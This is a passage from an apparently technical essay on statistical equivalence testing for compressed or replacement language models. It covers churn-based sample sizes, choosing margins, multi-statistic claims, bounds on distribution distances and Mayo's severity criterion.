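| Benchmark | Median churn | Singh's number of items | Items for an 80% chance of passing both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
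| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |

GPQA needs only about a third as many items as MMLU, although it is the harder test (the uncompressed models have a median accuracy of 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU). Singh concludes that the number of items needed depends on churn rather than difficulty. This follows from the formula, which contains churn but not accuracy.

The table is weaker evidence about which benchmarks have high churn. The number of comparisons per benchmark indicates that all the GPQA and MATH results come from a vendor's tests of compressed Llama 3.1 models, while all the MMLU and GSM8K results come from volunteers' compressed versions of 2023 models. Newer compression changes fewer answers, which may explain much of the gap between GPQA and MMLU. The GPQA and MATH results come from the same source, so the gap between them is better evidence that benchmarks differ.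 An evaluator should measure churn on a few hundred items with her own two models before planning the full test.

Some benchmarks are too small for a strict margin. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so even with 4.8% churn, the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance of passing is about 3 points.

### What published claims report

Singh audited 16 equivalence claims from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None of them declared a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but it was a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

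Small samples were not the main problem, since ten of the eleven claims that reported enough information for Singh to check their sample sizes used enough items for a margin of 2 points. The exception, the paper that introduced GPTQ, used 1,838 items when Singh's formula required 2,010. It would have had enough if its churn had been 11.8% rather than the estimated 13%. None of the claims reported churn, so Singh had to estimate it from similar comparisons. The stricter calculation above raises every requirement by 39%, so more of the claims might fall short under it.

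Singh's count of undersized evaluations went from one to five, then to four, and back to one. Singh got the higher counts by using the largest difference reported in each source as that source's margin, but withdrew this approach because a measured result is not a standard that the source had set.

Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should do five things:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
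3. Report churn as well as the net difference.
4. Compare the number of items used with the number required.
5. Release the result for each item.

None of the 16 sources released item-by-item results for the tasks in its claim, although three released them for other tasks. Such results usually take up only a few megabytes, and a reader who disagrees with the margin can use them to repeat the test with a different one.

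### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how much harm a difference would cause. If a company answers 100,000 medication questions a day, a 2-percentage-point drop in accuracy means 2,000 more wrong answers a day, which may be unacceptable. The same drop might not matter for a tool that suggests film titles.

Rare harms need much smaller margins. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer 0.5% of the time, a margin of 2 percentage points would allow a candidate that does so 2.5% of the time, five times as often. The evaluator could instead set the margin as a ratio, for example by allowing the rate to rise by no more than a quarter.

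Published studies often choose their margins in other ways. Choi and colleagues used 10 points because they had built their benchmark to let each difficulty level miss its target accuracy by up to that much. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether translation disturbed the difficulty levels, but too loose for deciding whether two models are interchangeable. On the English versions of the translated puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Gemini 3.1 scored 75.8%. With 2,400 puzzles, the 90% interval for this gap is about 5.7 to 9.5 points, so the two models would also count as equivalent under a 10-point margin.

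A small change in the margin can also change the conclusion. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared five ways of choosing which parts of a small language model process each token. All ten pairs passed at a margin of 0.03 in average prediction loss, although six of the differences were statistically detectable. A control design of a different kind was 0.033 better than the best of the five, so it fell outside the margin. At a margin of 0.02, the pair with the largest gap among the five (0.023) would also have failed, and at 0.04 the control might have passed.

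Iyer and colleagues also report the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass. It was 4 points for GPT-5.3-chat against GPT-5.2 and 7 points for GPT-5.3-chat against Claude Opus 4.6. This helps readers who would have chosen a different margin. The researchers still can't choose 7 points afterwards and report a pass, because any comparison would pass with a wide enough margin.

The people a mistake would harm, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in the margin. A company that wants to release a cheaper model has an incentive to choose a wide one. MLPerf avoids part of this problem because the consortium, not each vendor, sets the limits. The European Union's code of practice gives no number for its "negligible" margin, but regulators could agree on one with the company before it tests the model. Specialists could advise them, such as pharmacists on questions about dosage.

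Even a strict margin can allow a large decline over several releases. If a company compares each version only with the previous one, and each is 1.5 points worse, every version could pass at a margin of 2 points while accuracy falls by 15 points over ten releases. Comparing every version with one fixed reference model prevents this.

### Equivalence on a test that can't tell models apart

Two models can get equivalent scores on a test because it is too hard for both. In NOLLI, Llama 3.1 8B solved 2.3% of the translated puzzles in English and 1.2% in Korean. These scores are well within 10 points of each other, but they don't show that the model reasons equally well in both languages. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out models that solved less than 3% of the whole benchmark.

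The same problem may affect *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 47 people each used a five-point scale to rate how faithfully ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched an expert's answers. All 28 pairs among eight of the chatbots were equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points on a rescaled version of the ratings, and 24 of those pairs were equivalent within 3 points.

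The eight chatbots' average ratings were only 1.8 to 1.9 out of 5. People who have already rated one answer "mostly unfaithful" have little room to rate another lower, so real differences may not have shown up in the ratings. A correct answer that differed from the expert's could also get a low rating. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may compress differences and that the shared low scores may come from the method. The other two chatbots, Claude and Gemini, averaged 3.0 to 3.1, so the raters could detect a large difference, but this doesn't show that they could distinguish a poor answer from a very poor one.

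One safeguard is to include a system that should fail the test. Iyer and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this and argue that its failure shows their test does not pass every system. This is useful evidence, but GPT-4.1 was 8.4 points behind GPT-5.2, well beyond the 5-point margin. A better control would fall just outside the margin, like the one Ternovtsii and Bilak used.

### Claims that need several statistics

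An equivalence test can't detect differences that its statistic misses. In NOLLI, all 12 models passed an equivalence test on translated puzzles in English and Korean. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% of code-breaking puzzles with English letters and 5.7% of similar ones with Korean letters. NOLLI deliberately left these puzzles out of the test because the two versions require different steps. Someone who read only that the model was "equivalent in English and Korean" would be misled about its performance on them.

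To claim that two models behave alike, the evaluator therefore needs several statistics, each with its own margin. The table gives a possible set for a medical assistant. The last column shows how many answers she needs from each model for an 80% chance of passing that row's test, if the models are the same and she treats their answers as separate samples.

| Statistic | Reference model | Margin | Answers per model |
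|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosages | 1% | At most 0.5 points more | 4,900 |
| Harmful requests answered | 5% | At most 1 point more | 5,900 |
| Ordinary questions refused | 10% | 2 points either way | 3,900 |
| Average length | 212 words, standard deviation 100 | 10 words either way | 1,700 |

If the models must pass every test, she can run each one at the 5% level without a correction. Suppose the candidate gives too many wrong dosages. It can be declared equivalent by mistake only if it passes the dosage test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass other tests as well can't raise that chance. By contrast, when searching many statistics for any difference, each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

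She does need a correction if she plans to report whichever statistics pass. Without it, if 20 statistics all truly fall outside their margins, she could expect up to one to pass by chance.

Requiring every test to pass makes it harder to show that two models are alike, even when they are identical. If the four tests are independent and each has 80% power, two identical models will pass all of them only 41% of the time. Raising this to 80% requires about 95% power on each test, which takes about 50% to 70% more answers.

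### Margins for whole distributions

An evaluator could also set a margin for the distance between two output distributions. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that scores each model's outputs for a behaviour such as toxicity and compares the distributions of the scores. The test raises an alarm if the distributions differ by more than an adjustable tolerance, which prevents alarms over trivial changes.

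The test still assumes that the distance is within the tolerance unless the data show otherwise, so it may raise no alarm only because the auditor has too little data. To show that two distributions are close, she needs an upper limit on the distance between them.

When there are few possible answers, she can calculate one. With *k* possible answers and *n* samples from each model, standard probability bounds give, with at least 95% confidence,

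true total variation distance ≤ observed distance + √((k − 1) / n) + √(7.4 / n)

Suppose she asks a question with four options 10,000 times and observes a distance of 0.02. The upper limit is 0.02 + 0.017 + 0.027, or about 0.064, so the models pass at a margin of 0.1 on that question.

The formula is useless for long text. Even for a single token from Llama 3, which has 128,256 possibilities, the middle term is 3.6 with 10,000 samples, although the distance can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take about 51 million samples from each model. This is a worst case, and a calculation that accounted for most tokens being very unlikely could require fewer samples. But no feasible sample can rule out every difference in long answers, as explained in an earlier section.

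Setting the margin on maximum mean discrepancy is more practical, because the sampling error of that measure doesn't grow with the number of possible outputs. Passing the test means only that the models are close as measured by the chosen kernel, which may hardly distinguish "daily" from "hourly".

### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a more general rule for what a null result supports. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. She calls such a test severe.

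Applied to a null result, this means asking which differences the comparison would probably have revealed. For the claim that the candidate is less than *d* points worse than the reference model,

severity = Φ((d − observed loss) / standard error)

where Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in the earlier formula for power. In the earlier example, the candidate scored 0.5 points lower, with a standard error of 0.6 points on 2,500 questions and 1.9 points on 250.

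| Claim about the candidate | Severity with 2,500 questions | Severity with 250 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point worse | 80% | 60% |
| Less than 2 points worse | 99% | 79% |
| Less than 4 points worse | Over 99.9% | 97% |

If the candidate were really 2 points worse, the larger comparison would have shown a loss of more than 0.5 points 99% of the time, and the smaller one only 79% of the time. The larger comparison is therefore good evidence that the loss is under 2 points, but much weaker evidence that it is under 1 point.

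Severity uses the same arithmetic as a one-sided equivalence test, which passes when the severity is at least 95%. It shows how well the data support each possible limit on the difference, so a reader doesn't have to accept the evaluator's margin. Unlike "observed power", it doesn't assume that the true difference equals the observed one.

The rule also covers problems that standard errors don't show. If the evaluator measured only length, vocabulary and sentiment, her results would probably have looked much the same even if the candidate got dosages wrong, so they would be almost no evidence that its dosages are right.

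Bayesian critics object that severity ignores how plausible the claim was beforehand. Suppose an audit catches 95% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints are altered, about 5 of the 860 that pass will be altered, or 0.6%. If 900 are altered, about 45 of the 140 that pass will be altered, or 32%. A pass deserves far less trust in the second case, even though the audit is equally severe in both.

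Mayo answers that these percentages describe the group an endpoint came from, not how well the audit tested that endpoint. The distinction is fair, and it lets an evaluator report what her test could detect without agreeing with anyone on prior probabilities. But a customer deciding whether to rely on an endpoint needs both kinds of information. Nearly half of the endpoints that Zhang and colleagues audited failed an identity check, so a customer of an unofficial reseller should demand a more severe test than someone who buys directly from the model's developer.
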